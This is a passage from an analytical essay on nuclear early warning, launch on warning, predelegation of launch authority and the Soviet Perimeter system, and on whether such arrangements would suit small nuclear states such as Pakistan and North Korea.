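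A small state that borrows warning data depends on the lender to pass it on during a crisis, and the lender won't if it is the attacker or wants to stay out of the war. Borrowed warning also leaves little time to respond when a missile's flight is short. If China sent its satellite alerts straight to Pakistan, Islamabad would still hear about an Indian missile three to four minutes after launch. NTI estimates that India's new Pralay missile would hit the city in less than six minutes.

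### China's early warning counterstrike

China is far stronger than the six small states, but it is the best-documented case of a weaker nuclear power moving towards launch on warning. For decades it stored most of its warheads centrally at Baoji, sometimes hundreds of miles from the missile bases, according to Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle's *CMPR 2024 Thoughts* (2024), a blog post on the Pentagon's previous China report. To prepare for war, units would have had to load the warheads onto trucks and drive them to the missiles, possibly under attack. Chinese planners saw little need for speed and might have waited days before retaliating.

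Hooda (2020) argued that American progress in precision weapons, missile defence and surveillance was eroding confidence in this arrangement and might push China towards launch on warning. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment had already noted that China's 2015 defence white paper was the first to mention improving "strategic early warning" for its nuclear forces. In *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture*, an article for The Diplomat, Zhao (2015) wrote that this might mean a system like the American and Russian ones, though he gave that as only one possible reading. The white paper also repeated China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

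Evidence since then supports Zhao's reading. In 2021 satellite images revealed three fields of missile silos in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, each able to hold scores of solid-fuel intercontinental missiles (Wieninger 2025, *China's Nuclear Rise*). The Department of Defense estimates that China has loaded more than 100 of these silos. It also reports that China launched two more satellites that probably carry infrared sensors in 2024 and early 2025, and that several large radars, which can detect missiles thousands of kilometres away, can probably confirm the satellites' detections. In December 2024 Chinese crews at a training centre fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as they would have to in a real attack.

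The department calls the posture "early warning counterstrike", which is effectively launch on warning. China still promises no first use, but a counterstrike of this kind keeps that promise only if the warning is true, because launching on a false one would start a nuclear war.

Scholars disagree with the most alarmed officials about how far China has gone. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, a study for a Pentagon agency, concluded that China has everything it needs for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture: sensors, forces it can launch at short notice, and a command system that can process warnings and send out orders. But they found that China did not appear to have adopted the posture yet. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026), from a research centre at a US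 nuclear weapons laboratory, warned more generally that worst-case predictions about China's forces are possible but "not necessarily the most likely". The Defense Department is also cautious, saying that China "probably made progress" in 2024 and will keep refining and practising launch on warning for the rest of the decade.

China's ability to launch before an attack lands depends heavily on where its warheads are. The US Defense Department counts missiles in silos, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that nearly all the warheads are still in storage. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes a prompt-launch capability as a major departure from decades of Chinese practice. Corruption may also have left some equipment in poor shape. The Defense Department mentions silo lids that did not work properly, and China has removed several commanders of its missile force.

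China's use of AI is the part of its example that other states are most likely to copy. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) finds few signs in Chinese military and technical writing of the two-sensor check that the United States uses. Chinese engineers want to merge satellite and radar data and let machine-learning models produce a single verdict. Merging is faster and makes the system less vulnerable to noise or the failure of one sensor. But an officer looking at one combined verdict may not be able to tell whether two sensors detected a missile or one sensor detected it very clearly.

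Richter and Tom connect this to Chinese writers' worries. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical papers on AI found that Chinese researchers cared most about missing a real attack, while American analysts paid more attention to false alarms. A Chinese weapons researcher later won official praise for removing security checks that slowed command. Chinese writers also know the danger, and one warned against automated retaliation in the army's newspaper in 2021, citing false alarms from the 1980s. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate the launch itself, but they admit that nobody outside China can be confident about its rules for confirming an attack. Their evidence is mostly engineering papers, which may reflect researchers' interests better than what commanders would do.

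### How an attacker could beat the warning

The simplest way to shorten a missile's flight time is to fire it from closer in. In *Depressed Trajectories* (1982), the CIA doubted that Soviet submarines would use low trajectories against the United States, and thought it more likely that a few would move nearer to the American coast and fire on normal paths. This would have shortened flight times by less than low trajectories, but would not have required an unproven way of flying the missile. Against a small state with a weak navy, an attacker could do the same with less risk of losing the submarines. It could also base missiles in a neighbouring country.

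In a 1968 history held in the National Security Archive's collection, the US Strategic Air Command called firing on warning "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos. But submarines can also leave less time to fire than any other launcher, which undermines much of the reason for building a launch-on-warning system. A state that wanted such a system to protect its silos from submarine missiles would have to cut its alert and launch times to a few minutes and keep them there day and night.

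An attacker could also target the warning sensors. The Department of Defense says China has lasers and jammers that can disrupt satellites, missiles that can destroy those in low orbits, and at least one satellite with robotic arms that has already moved another satellite. It thinks China probably intends to develop missiles that can reach every orbit, including the high ones where warning satellites usually sit. A small state might own only two or three satellites and a couple of large radars at known locations, so an attacker with such weapons would have few targets. Disabling these sensors would itself be a sign of attack, though an ambiguous one, and the leader would have to decide whether to launch on that sign alone.

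Confusing the sensors may work better than destroying them. Pimpale thinks attackers are unlikely to hack launch-on-warning systems outright, but that software flaws found by AI could delay warnings or make officers doubt them. He points to Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI can find such flaws. Doubt may be enough, because a leader who has only a few minutes and asks for one more check has probably already lost the chance to fire. Chambers and colleagues raise the opposite risk, that a third party might feed a warning system false data showing an attack when there is none.

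Cruise missiles and bombers may give no usable warning, because infrared satellites are designed to detect the large, hot plume of a ballistic missile and these weapons give off far less heat. South Asian Voices' *Launching an Expanded Missile Flight Test Notification Regime* adds that cruise missiles show up poorly on radar and are hard to track. Richter and Tom found that Chinese researchers discuss detecting them for air defence, not as a trigger for nuclear retaliation. This leaves a large gap in China's posture, and the gap would be larger for a state with worse radars.

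Speed can have the same effect as stealth. India's BrahMos cruise missile flies at about three times the speed of sound, and *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* puts its flight time to Pakistani territory at two to five minutes. Pakistan's slower cruise missiles would take 10 to 15 minutes to reach India, but the longer flight gives India more time to react only if it detects the missiles on the way.

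A leader may see a conventional attack clearly and still not know what to do. In June 2025 Iran fired about 150 ballistic missiles at Israel in its first two waves, and only tens in each of the waves that followed. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* attributes much of the decline to a methodical Israeli campaign against Iran's mobile launchers and missile stores, and suggests that China should worry about its own launchers. During such a campaign, there is no single moment to launch on warning. Each round of strikes destroys a few more launchers, and the victim must choose between losing them and starting a nuclear war over a conventional attack. One Chinese commentator cited by Richter and Tom argued that a state can't tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile carries a nuclear warhead, and may feel forced to consider using nuclear weapons first.

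### Who is left without usable warning

India and Pakistan have the least to gain from early warning against each other. NTI thinks it extremely unlikely that news of a launch would reach either prime minister before the missile landed. In *When early warning is no warning*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004) proposed that both countries agree not to install nuclear early-warning systems, arguing that the systems would have no significant use and would make accidental nuclear war more likely. Their calculation is over 20 years old, but the distances have not changed and missiles have become faster.

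India's position against China is better. Missiles fired at New Delhi from western or central China would travel 2,000 to 3,000 km, taking roughly 12 to 15 minutes on an ordinary trajectory. If India had sensors as good as China's and could launch as fast as the United States, it would have one to four minutes to decide. That is probably too little for a careful decision, though a government that feared losing its missiles might still want the option.

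North Korea has almost no time to launch before an attack from the South lands. Seoul is about 200 km from Pyongyang, and a ballistic missile covers that distance in roughly three and a half minutes plus the time its motor burns. North Korea would have longer against missiles fired from the American mainland, but the United States would have little reason to start with those when it could use aircraft, submarines and bases much nearer.

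Israel has better sensors than the others and, for now, no nuclear-armed neighbour, so warning is more useful to it for intercepting conventional missiles than for launching its own nuclear ones. Britain and France could expect at least some notice of a Russian attack, but their submarines at sea don't need it to retaliate.

A state that can't count on a few minutes' warning of incoming missiles may still get hours or days of warning that an enemy is preparing to strike. Chambers and colleagues call this pre-tactical warning, and it can come from signs such as unusual movements of aircraft or submarines. Pakistan or North Korea could use that time to disperse its launchers with warheads already fitted to the missiles. That would protect the weapons better than a radar could, but it would also leave armed missiles with crews far from the leader.

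## Who may fire if the leader is dead or cut off?

Once a state has sent armed missiles out of their garrisons, it must decide what the crews should do if the leader dies or stops answering. The United States and Britain have delegated some of that decision to their officers in advance, and Pakistan probably plans to do so in a crisis.

### What a leader can hand over

In the simplest form of predelegation, a commander may fire if an attack has happened and he cannot reach anyone above him. His authority ends when contact is restored.

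A leader can also limit the authority to certain weapons. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers think the case for predelegation is strongest for defensive weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles with nuclear warheads. Crews have only moments to use these weapons. The American ones would have exploded mostly over the United States and Canada, which is less likely to widen a war than a strike on enemy soil.

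Another form is a written order that a commander opens only after the leader's death. The leader may already have decided whether to retaliate, in which case the commander judges only whether it is time to open the order.

Feaver and Geers prefer predelegation to a line of succession. In the United States, the presidency passes to the vice president, then to the leaders of the House and Senate, then to the cabinet. Few of these people would know the war plans well enough to run a nuclear war, and one attack might kill or isolate most of them. If command passed down the military chain instead, several people might each believe they were acting as president as communications failed and came back. Predelegation avoids this and costs almost nothing compared with communications that could survive any attack. But the president must decide how far down the authority goes, how much discretion to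 allow, and how much to reveal. Knowing that such orders exist gives an enemy more reason to hold back, but knowing the details may help it find a way around them.

### Locks and codes

Narang notes that a modern permissive action link allows only a few attempts at the code and is hard to bypass, but that its purpose has always been to delay unauthorised use, because prevention cannot be guaranteed. If only the capital holds the code, a predelegated commander cannot exercise his legal right to fire once the capital is destroyed.

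Feaver and Geers conclude that predelegation works only if the commander has everything he needs to issue a valid launch order. Subordinates who receive that order cannot tell whether the conditions for it have been met, so a commander who wanted to start a war could make his order look legitimate.

Arceneaux therefore sorts states by when their crews gain the ability to fire, whatever the formal rules on authority.

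| Pattern | When crews can fire | Weapons in peacetime | Locks | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | Late in a crisis | In parts, in separate places | Strong | Decapitation | India |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | In parts, close together | Crews can bypass them | Unintended escalation | Pakistan |
| Delegative | Always | Assembled, on their launchers | Few or none | Accidental or unauthorised use | Britain |

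India has gone furthest in keeping the ability to fire away from soldiers. The prime minister's office must approve arming the weapons, dispersing them, fitting them to missiles or aircraft, and releasing them to the military. Until at least the mid-2000s, one civilian agency held the fissile cores, another the triggers and detonators, and the armed forces only the launchers. Indian officials and retired officers also told Arceneaux about coded locks, and the government appears to keep the codes. If the prime minister dies, a designated successor can give the order. If the successor cannot reach the crews either, India probably cannot retaliate, however many launchers survive.

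Sealed canisters and submarines will make central control harder to maintain, because the warhead is already on the missile and codes must prevent unauthorized launch, as storing the two separately used to do. Arceneaux's interviewees nevertheless expect central control to last. On a submarine, that would mean the crew could carry a complete, working arsenal and still be unable to use it after the government was destroyed.

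### Eisenhower's instructions

The United States is the best-documented case of predelegation. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified papers for the National Security Archive, traces the practice there to the mid-1950s, when President Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons for air defence. Eisenhower signed a broader authorisation on 22 May 1957. Officials took until late 1959 to turn it into instructions for commanders, and were still revising the text in May 1960.

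The instructions went to the most senior commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. These commanders could use nuclear weapons without a presidential decision if Soviet or Chinese forces had attacked the United States or major American forces abroad and there was no time to reach the president. Their authority lasted only until they could reach him or someone empowered to act for him.

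The orders to individual commands were stricter about retaliation for an attack on the United States itself. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, an order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff published by the Office of the Historian, allowed it only if a nuclear attack had been confirmed through procedures the president had approved and the commander could not communicate with the Joint Chiefs. The matching *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to warn his bomber crews that they might be called back before they reached their targets. Much of both documents is still secret.

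Eisenhower worried about how far down the chain of command the authority to fire might pass. At a June 1958 meeting he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", by which, according to the National Security Archive, he meant an officer such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. He also tightened the wording several times so that no officer could assume the authority by accident or on false information.

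Even so, the authority covered much more than a dead or unreachable president. Burr points out that, for attacks on American forces overseas, the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attack. If Soviet troops had overrun American forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have started the nuclear war himself. This fitted American strategy at the time, which relied on early nuclear use to stop a Soviet invasion. A government worried about conventional defeat will be tempted to widen the conditions for firing in the same way.

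Feaver and Geers recount that General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. By contrast, the conditions in the later instructions, as far as they are public, describe attacks that have already begun.

It is less clear what later presidents kept. Documents released in 1998 suggest that Kennedy and Johnson continued the arrangement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. By October 1968, a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had been killed or could not be found. Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that commanders could retaliate against one country without striking the other, and would answer a conventional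 attack with conventional weapons. The older version lacked these limits, which suggests that instructions written for one emergency can easily produce an absurd result in another.

Feaver and Geers report that the United States planned to revoke some or all of these provisions in 1976. Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, which would mean the practice continued in some form after 1976. Unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that parts of it still existed. Feaver and Geers say the public does not know whether any of it remains.

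The first published reference to Eisenhower's predelegation instructions came in the early 1980s, more than 20 years after he approved them, and the US government took nearly two more decades to release the details. A small nuclear state with a closed political system could likewise predelegate launch authority without outsiders learning of it for decades.

The American arrangement would also help a small state less than it helped the United States. A handful of top generals spread across two continents were unlikely to die in one attack, and each had a headquarters that could reach his own forces. In a small country the equivalent officers may work in the same city as the leader. If an attack killed them too, or cut their links to the crews, predelegation would help only if it extended much further down the chain of command, to the level that Eisenhower refused to consider.

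### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain did delegate further down the chain of command. All its nuclear weapons are now on submarines, and the captain of the submarine on patrol may have to act with no living superior. Gower (2019) describes the arrangement in *United Kingdom*. He commanded two submarines and was the defence ministry's senior policy officer for nuclear command and control.

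In Britain, only the prime minister can order a launch. In a crisis the prime minister may name nuclear deputies, ministers who can decide if the prime minister dies. In case an attack also kills the deputies and destroys communications, each new prime minister writes a letter to the captain of each of Britain's four missile submarines soon after taking office. The captain opens it only if a long series of checks leads him to conclude that Britain has suffered a devastating strike. The government made these arrangements public in 2008, but only the serving prime minister knows what the letters contain. According to Forces News, people who follow the subject believe there are four possibilities: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under American or Australian command.

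The third choice delegates the whole decision to the captain. If the prime minister has instead ordered the captain to retaliate, the captain has to judge only whether the country has really been destroyed. The difference hardly matters to an enemy, which cannot rule out retaliation whatever the letter contains.

British submarines have no permissive action links (coded locks), and Gower infers from the last-resort policy that each boat sails with all the information it needs to fire at a wide range of adversaries. UK Defence Journal states that a captain can launch with the support of his crew and no code from London. When a peer asked in 1995 whether the new Trident missiles would have coded locks, the government declined to comment on the details (Hansard, 1995). By 2007 the defence ministry was willing to argue, in a statement that Arceneaux quotes, that such locks "are not relevant"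 on a submarine because so many people must act together to launch a missile.

The captain's hardest task is to establish that London has been destroyed. A submarine on patrol stays silent to avoid detection, and Gower explains that the command system never requires it to reply. The captain therefore cannot radio home to ask whether anyone is alive, and would have to judge from the signals that have stopped. Gower reports that in more than 50 years of patrols the system has never failed to deliver a test firing message when required, though he accepts that nobody can test it in the conditions that would follow a nuclear attack.

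The captain at least has time to check, because the missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire and a hidden submarine loses nothing by waiting. A truck-mounted missile in a small country under bombardment might be destroyed within hours. Britain's arrangement is relatively tolerable because its weapons are hard to find. A state that copied the letters because it feared AI had made its own weapons easy to find would lack the condition that makes them safer.

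### Pakistan's battlefield missiles

Officially, Pakistan keeps its nuclear weapons under central control. A National Command Authority chaired by the prime minister has overseen them since 2000, and the military-led Strategic Plans Division runs the arsenal day to day. In peacetime the stored warheads are partly disassembled. Khalid Kidwai, the general who ran the division from 2000 to 2013, has said that the weapons also carry locks requiring a twelve-digit code.

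Pakistan's short-range Nasr missile strains this arrangement. India's army had been studying a plan, known as Cold Start, to seize a slice of Pakistani territory before Pakistan could use its larger nuclear weapons. In 2015 Kidwai explained that Pakistan had built the Nasr to convince India that it had no room for even a limited conventional war. The missile has to be near the fighting to hit an invading army, so its crew could lose contact with headquarters or face Indian tanks within days, perhaps hours. If permission to fire came only after long deliberation, the missile would do little to stop a fast advance.

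Arceneaux does not believe that control would stay central in a war, and concludes that Pakistan plans to assemble its weapons early in a crisis and give lower commanders the ability to fire them. Analysts think the parts are stored no more than ten kilometres apart, which would make assembly quick. Mahmud Durrani, a retired general who later became national security adviser, suggested in 2004 that military bases hold the codes and that lower-level officers can put them together at their commanders' direction. Technical teams on the bases can probably bypass the locks anyway. Feroz Hassan Khan, a former officer of the Strategic Plans Division, wrote in 2003 that the units must be "technically self-sufficient and capable of launch" even if no order arrives.

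This evidence shows that a unit cut off from headquarters could probably fire, but nobody outside Pakistan has produced an order that tells a unit when it may. Some of the most telling statements are also more than 20 years old and predate the Nasr. Pakistani officials also have reasons to give conflicting accounts of the system. They want India to believe that an invasion would trigger nuclear use, but they want the rest of the world to believe that no officer could fire without authorization.

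### Do small arsenals stay under control?

Political scientists were arguing about such cases before India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. Feaver's *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* based its predictions on general reasoning because there were so few facts. According to *Rethinking Command and Control* (2015), the most recent nuclear event he could draw on was India's 1974 test.

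Feaver saw two pressures on a new nuclear state. The first is urgency, because a state with few weapons, little territory and a nuclear-armed enemy may feel that it must use its weapons quickly or lose them, and so may loosen control over them. The second is trust between politicians and soldiers. A government can delegate more safely to officers it trusts, and will keep control itself if it fears them. Scott Sagan also expected vulnerable states to loosen control, and added that military organisations tend to want custody of their weapons and freedom to use them. Both concluded that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous.

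Jordan Seng disagreed in *Less Is More* (1997), arguing that a small arsenal is easier to control than a large one. A government with a few dozen warheads needs fewer guards, crews and storage sites than the superpowers did, and a simpler organisation to run them. Its leaders can know their nuclear officers personally.

India's record supports Seng's argument. India has two nuclear-armed neighbours that could strike it within minutes, and its politicians need not fear a coup, so both of Feaver's pressures should have produced delegation. Yet it has kept its weapons under tight civilian control since it built them. Pakistan has done the same in peacetime, but its apparent plan to hand over control in a crisis is much closer to what Feaver and Sagan feared. A small arsenal is easy to guard when it is kept at a few storage sites. Once the state disperses it among dozens of launchers, its size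 no longer helps much, and each weapon lost is a larger share of the total than it would be in a large arsenal.

Arceneaux thinks that fear of a disarming strike explains little about why states do or don't delegate launch authority. In his theory, a state delegates mainly because a stronger neighbour could defeat it with conventional forces, as India could defeat Pakistan. Where no such neighbour exists and the regime is stable, delegation depends on how much independence the armed forces already have, which is far more in Britain than in India. He counts his theory as correct in nine of ten cases, though he classified the cases himself and concedes that the data on North Korea are thin.

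If Arceneaux is right, better AI for finding missiles would not by itself make small states delegate launch authority. His evidence is weaker than it looks, because it mostly concerns preemption. He notes that Britain let its bomber command act without political approval years before it feared for the bombers. But the letters of last resort exist because of decapitation. Gower attributes them to the risk that one overwhelming attack could leave a country as small as Britain without a government. Eisenhower's instructions were also partly a response to the danger that nobody could reach the president in time.

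The past also offers no good test of a sudden change in exposure. India has lived with roughly the same exposure for its whole nuclear history and has adapted to it. A government that learned within a year or two that its rival could track its launchers, or that had watched a foreign leader die as Khamenei did, might keep its crisis arrangements in force all the time. With weapons assembled and locks open in peacetime, little of the advantage Seng described would remain.

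### The price for a ruler who fears his officers

Some rulers have more reason to fear their own generals than a foreign strike. To them, an officer who can fire a nuclear weapon without permission can also use it to bargain, refuse orders or decide who governs. Arceneaux argues that such rulers centralise control to keep resources from rivals, retain the prestige the weapons bring, and stop anyone dangerous from obtaining one.

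Pakistan's politicians tried to control the country's nuclear weapons programme and failed. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started it in 1972, put a close friend in charge of the atomic energy commission and tried to keep the army out. General Zia ul-Haq overthrew him in 1977 and took over the programme. Bhutto's daughter Benazir had to promise not to alter nuclear policy before she became prime minister in 1988. The army has kept control ever since. Delegation may look acceptable to Pakistan because it only passes authority from one army officer to another. The army still worries about its own people, and since the scandal over A. Q. Khan, a scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad, it has checked the associates, politics, finances and mental health of everyone in the programme every two years.

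Indian politicians had the same fear, though India has never had a coup. Arun Prakash, a retired head of the navy, told Arceneaux that civilians kept the weapons from the armed forces partly because possession would give the military too much power at home. The army, navy and air force take turns commanding the nuclear force, and its commander often moves on to another post, so he would risk his career by challenging the government.

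These precautions protect the ruler by slowing retaliation, and an enemy can exploit the delay. A ruler who keeps tight control of the weapons in peacetime but releases them in a crisis gives his officers the means to overthrow or defy him when his authority is weakest. Feaver and Geers add that taking back launch authority is simple in principle, since it should happen as soon as communications return, but would be difficult in a fast-moving war. A commander who had held launch authority for two days might not want to return it.

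A frightened ruler would want an officer to gain the power to fire only after the ruler is dead. A sealed letter cannot guarantee that if the weapons have no locks, because the crew could fire without opening it. The Soviet Perimeter system came closer, because its bunker crew received launch authority only when the leadership seemed to be dead. Kim Jong Un, whose nuclear law provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system, has an obvious reason to want something similar.

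## How did the Soviet Perimeter system work, and would it suit a small state?

Perimeter backed up the normal Soviet command system. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, explains that the Russian president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a portable terminal, known as the nuclear briefcase. The missile forces may fire once at least two of the three send a code. Perimeter exists in case an attack kills all three or cuts them off from the missiles.

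Most of what outsiders know about how Perimeter worked comes from a few Soviet officers and engineers who talked after the Cold War. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993), a newspaper article based on interviews with some of them, made the system widely known. The journalist David Hoffman gave a fuller account in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, drawing on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system. Beudot's student journal essay, *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, summarises Hoffman's account.

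### From activation to launch

Blair, Beudot and Schwartz and Horowitz broadly agree on the order of events:

1. During a crisis, senior leaders or the general staff switch the system on.
2. Sensors check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring such things as light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure.
3. The system checks whether it still has a working link to the leadership.
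4. If the sensors have registered explosions and the link is dead, launch authority passes to a duty crew in a protected bunker.
5. Command rockets take off and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles, which fire without any action by their own crews.

Nicholas Thompson's 2009 *Wired* article, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, also describes how the system could stand down. If the link to the general staff still worked and between 15 minutes and an hour passed with no further sign of attack, the system would shut off, because somebody was presumably still alive to order retaliation.

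According to Blair, the general staff held the codes that unlocked the missiles, so that lower-ranking officers could not fire on their own. To activate Perimeter, the general staff sent a "fail deadly" message containing a component of those codes, which the bunker needed to put together a valid order. The crew received that component only in a crisis, which avoided the problem that coded locks pose for predelegation.

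The command rockets bypassed the missile crews because the crews had proved unreliable. Beudot reports that many Soviet officers who received a launch order in exercises tried to call headquarters to confirm it. Once, when the missile forces went on high alert by accident, all but one officer did nothing or called to check. After a real decapitation strike, nobody would have answered those calls. The United States also kept radio transmitters on some Minuteman missiles from the 1960s until 1991 to broadcast orders if other links failed, but American crews still had to carry out the orders.

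Accounts differ on how high the rockets flew. Beudot says they broadcast from 30 miles up, while Blair describes a 30-minute flight across all the Soviet missile fields. Both cannot be right, because a rocket that peaked at 30 miles would fall back in three or four minutes, and only receivers within about 800 km would have a direct line to it. Soviet missile fields stretched across thousands of kilometres, so Blair's longer and much higher flight is more plausible.

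Soviet crews tested the whole sequence on 13 November 1984. The general staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent the activation message to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. American intelligence tracked both launches, about 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing unusual in them. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, a blog post that shares its title with Hoffman's book, calls the episode an "unexceptional moment" that people soon forgot.

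Several details remain unsettled:

| Detail | Blair's 1993 account | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Crew's task | "Certain mechanical procedures" | Three officers decide whether to launch (Beudot) |
| Place | Radio bunker 40 miles south of Moscow | Deep under the Urals (Beudot) |
| Command rockets | In SS-17 silos or on SS-25 trucks; an SS-20 in the test | 15A11, a converted UR-100 missile (Ryabikhin) |
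| Weapons it could fire | Modern land-based intercontinental missiles | Submarine missiles too (Ryabikhin) |
| Entry into service | Not given | 1985 (Beudot); 1986 (Ryabikhin, from the defence ministry) |

The crew's task matters most, and accounts of it differ. Blair wrote in 1993 that everything apart from the crew's mechanical procedures was "totally automated", with electronic devices forming and transmitting the order. He later called the system semi-automatic. Yarynich and Hoffman say the decision was left to the officers on duty. Both descriptions may fit the same equipment, since an officer who has to carry out a procedure can also refuse to. The evidence favours the account in which the officers decided, because Yarynich had worked on the system and Blair moved towards that view.

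Nobody knows whether the officers would have refused to launch. Yarynich called them a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might see no point in launching when half the world was already gone. Hoffman expected a well-drilled crew to push the button. The missile officers who phoned headquarters during exercises are weak evidence for Yarynich's view, because Perimeter's crew would have had nobody to phone. Silence from headquarters was one of the conditions for firing.

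### Waiting instead of firing on warning

By the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could destroy Moscow about six minutes after launch. They also doubted their ability to decide in that time. Beudot describes Leonid Brezhnev's dread of having to order a retaliatory strike, and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country during the 1984 test, spent much of his short rule in a hospital bed.

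Yarynich explained that Perimeter gave such leaders another choice. A leader who received an alarming but unclear report could switch the system on and wait. If the report was false, no explosion would follow and the system would stand down. If it was true, retaliation would still come after his death. Without Perimeter, he might have felt he had to fire at once based on a radar signal.

This argument is serious and makes Perimeter look safer than launch on warning. But it comes from people who had built the system and had reason to defend it, and the Soviet Union kept the option of launching on warning. Perimeter also did nothing to protect missiles in their silos. A leader who waited would lose most of them, which Soviet leaders could accept because they had so many. Beudot counts 1,398 intercontinental missile launchers in 1985, carrying at least 6,420 warheads. If only 5 per cent had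 survived, the command rockets could still have launched about 70 missiles carrying more than 300 warheads.

Soviet leaders also considered fully automating retaliation. Khrushchev boasted in 1959 that "our rockets will fire automatically", which was untrue at the time. Hoffman reports that designers later discussed a version with no duty crew, but that it went no further. *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post by the arms researcher Pavel Podvig, quotes Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complaining that nobody had paid proper attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system. The top command would have activated it in a crisis. Podvig states that the Soviet Union never built this system, and that people often mistake Perimeter, a communication system, for it.

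Belyakov wanted to notify the adversary, but Perimeter's managers kept the system top secret. That looks like a mistake, because guaranteed retaliation cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Schwartz and Horowitz have found in surveys that automated threats can be somewhat more credible than others, but the Soviet Union never made such a threat. The Western public learned of Perimeter only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when The Independent and other newspapers reported Blair's claim that Boris Yeltsin had inherited a doomsday machine.

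Thompson gives two explanations for the secrecy. The Soviet military feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system if they knew about it. And if its purpose was to steady Soviet leaders, foreigners didn't need to know about it. The second explanation fits Yarynich's account well, perhaps suspiciously well. Soviet officials kept nearly everything about their nuclear forces secret, so they may have hidden this system simply out of habit.

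### What Russia still has

Russia has confirmed that Perimeter exists but has revealed very little else. General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of its missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that the system was still on combat duty. In 2019, Ryabikhin wrote that its characteristics were unknown and that much of what circulates is rumour, mostly from Western media. He mentions an unconfirmed claim, without naming a source, that its central component runs on artificial intelligence software. That software may be only a program that follows rules.

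In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, told a Russian military weekly that Perimeter worked and that engineers had improved it. He also said that by the time it acted, Russia would have only the few weapons that had survived the first strike. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the system by its nickname, the "Dead Hand", while trading threats with Donald Trump in July 2025. His remark shows that the name is used as a slogan, but it isn't evidence of the system's condition.

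The phrase "on combat duty" does not make clear whether the sensors are always on. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia kept the system on alert at all times, but he also described the general staff activating it in a crisis. Crews may staff the bunker day and night but receive the codes only when someone sends the activation message.

### What a small state could copy

A small state could obtain most of the parts. The sensors and rules date from the 1970s and 1980s, and broadcasting across a small country is easier than broadcasting across the Soviet Union, since a rocket at an altitude of 100 km would have a direct line of sight to receivers up to about 1,100 km away. The obstacles are the weapons, the timing of the attack and the signals.

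A broadcast is useless if no missile can receive it and fire. Let q be the probability that a valid order gets through to the surviving weapons. If N weapons sit in separate places and the attacker destroys each with probability k, the chance of any retaliation is q(1 − k^N). Perimeter can raise only q. Suppose it raised q from 0.3 to 0.9, figures chosen purely for illustration. For a state with 50 weapons:

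| Chance of destroying each weapon (k) | Chance of retaliation without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 0.998 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

So the system is worth most to a state whose weapons are already fairly hard to destroy. If AI-assisted surveillance pushes k towards 1, the small state gets very little for its money. Small nuclear states have also never had the redundancy against a first strike that huge Cold War arsenals gave the United States and Russia. Cimbala, a political scientist, argues in the *Naval War College Review* that cutting those arsenals has made a combined cyber and nuclear attack more alarming.

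The Soviet missiles also stood in their silos with warheads fitted, ready for a radio command. Indian, Pakistani and North Korean warheads are in storage in peacetime. Before a broadcast could launch them, crews would have to take the warheads out of their bunkers, mount them on missiles and drive the trucks to firing positions. The state would also need to have built its truck-mounted launchers to fire by remote control, as Blair says the Soviet Union had done. Otherwise the broadcast would have to pass an order to a crew, who might hesitate as the Soviet officers did in their exercises.

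Perimeter's best safeguard was that it did nothing until the leadership turned it on, so it depended on leaders seeing a crisis coming. Israel killed Ali Khamenei at a morning meeting, before the first wave of strikes had given him any reason to hand over power. If a ruler died that way with the system switched off, it would not retaliate. A ruler who feared that kind of strike most would be tempted to leave the system on permanently. The codes would then be in the bunker during every power cut, exercise and earthquake, and the design would lose most of the safety that Yarynich claimed for it.

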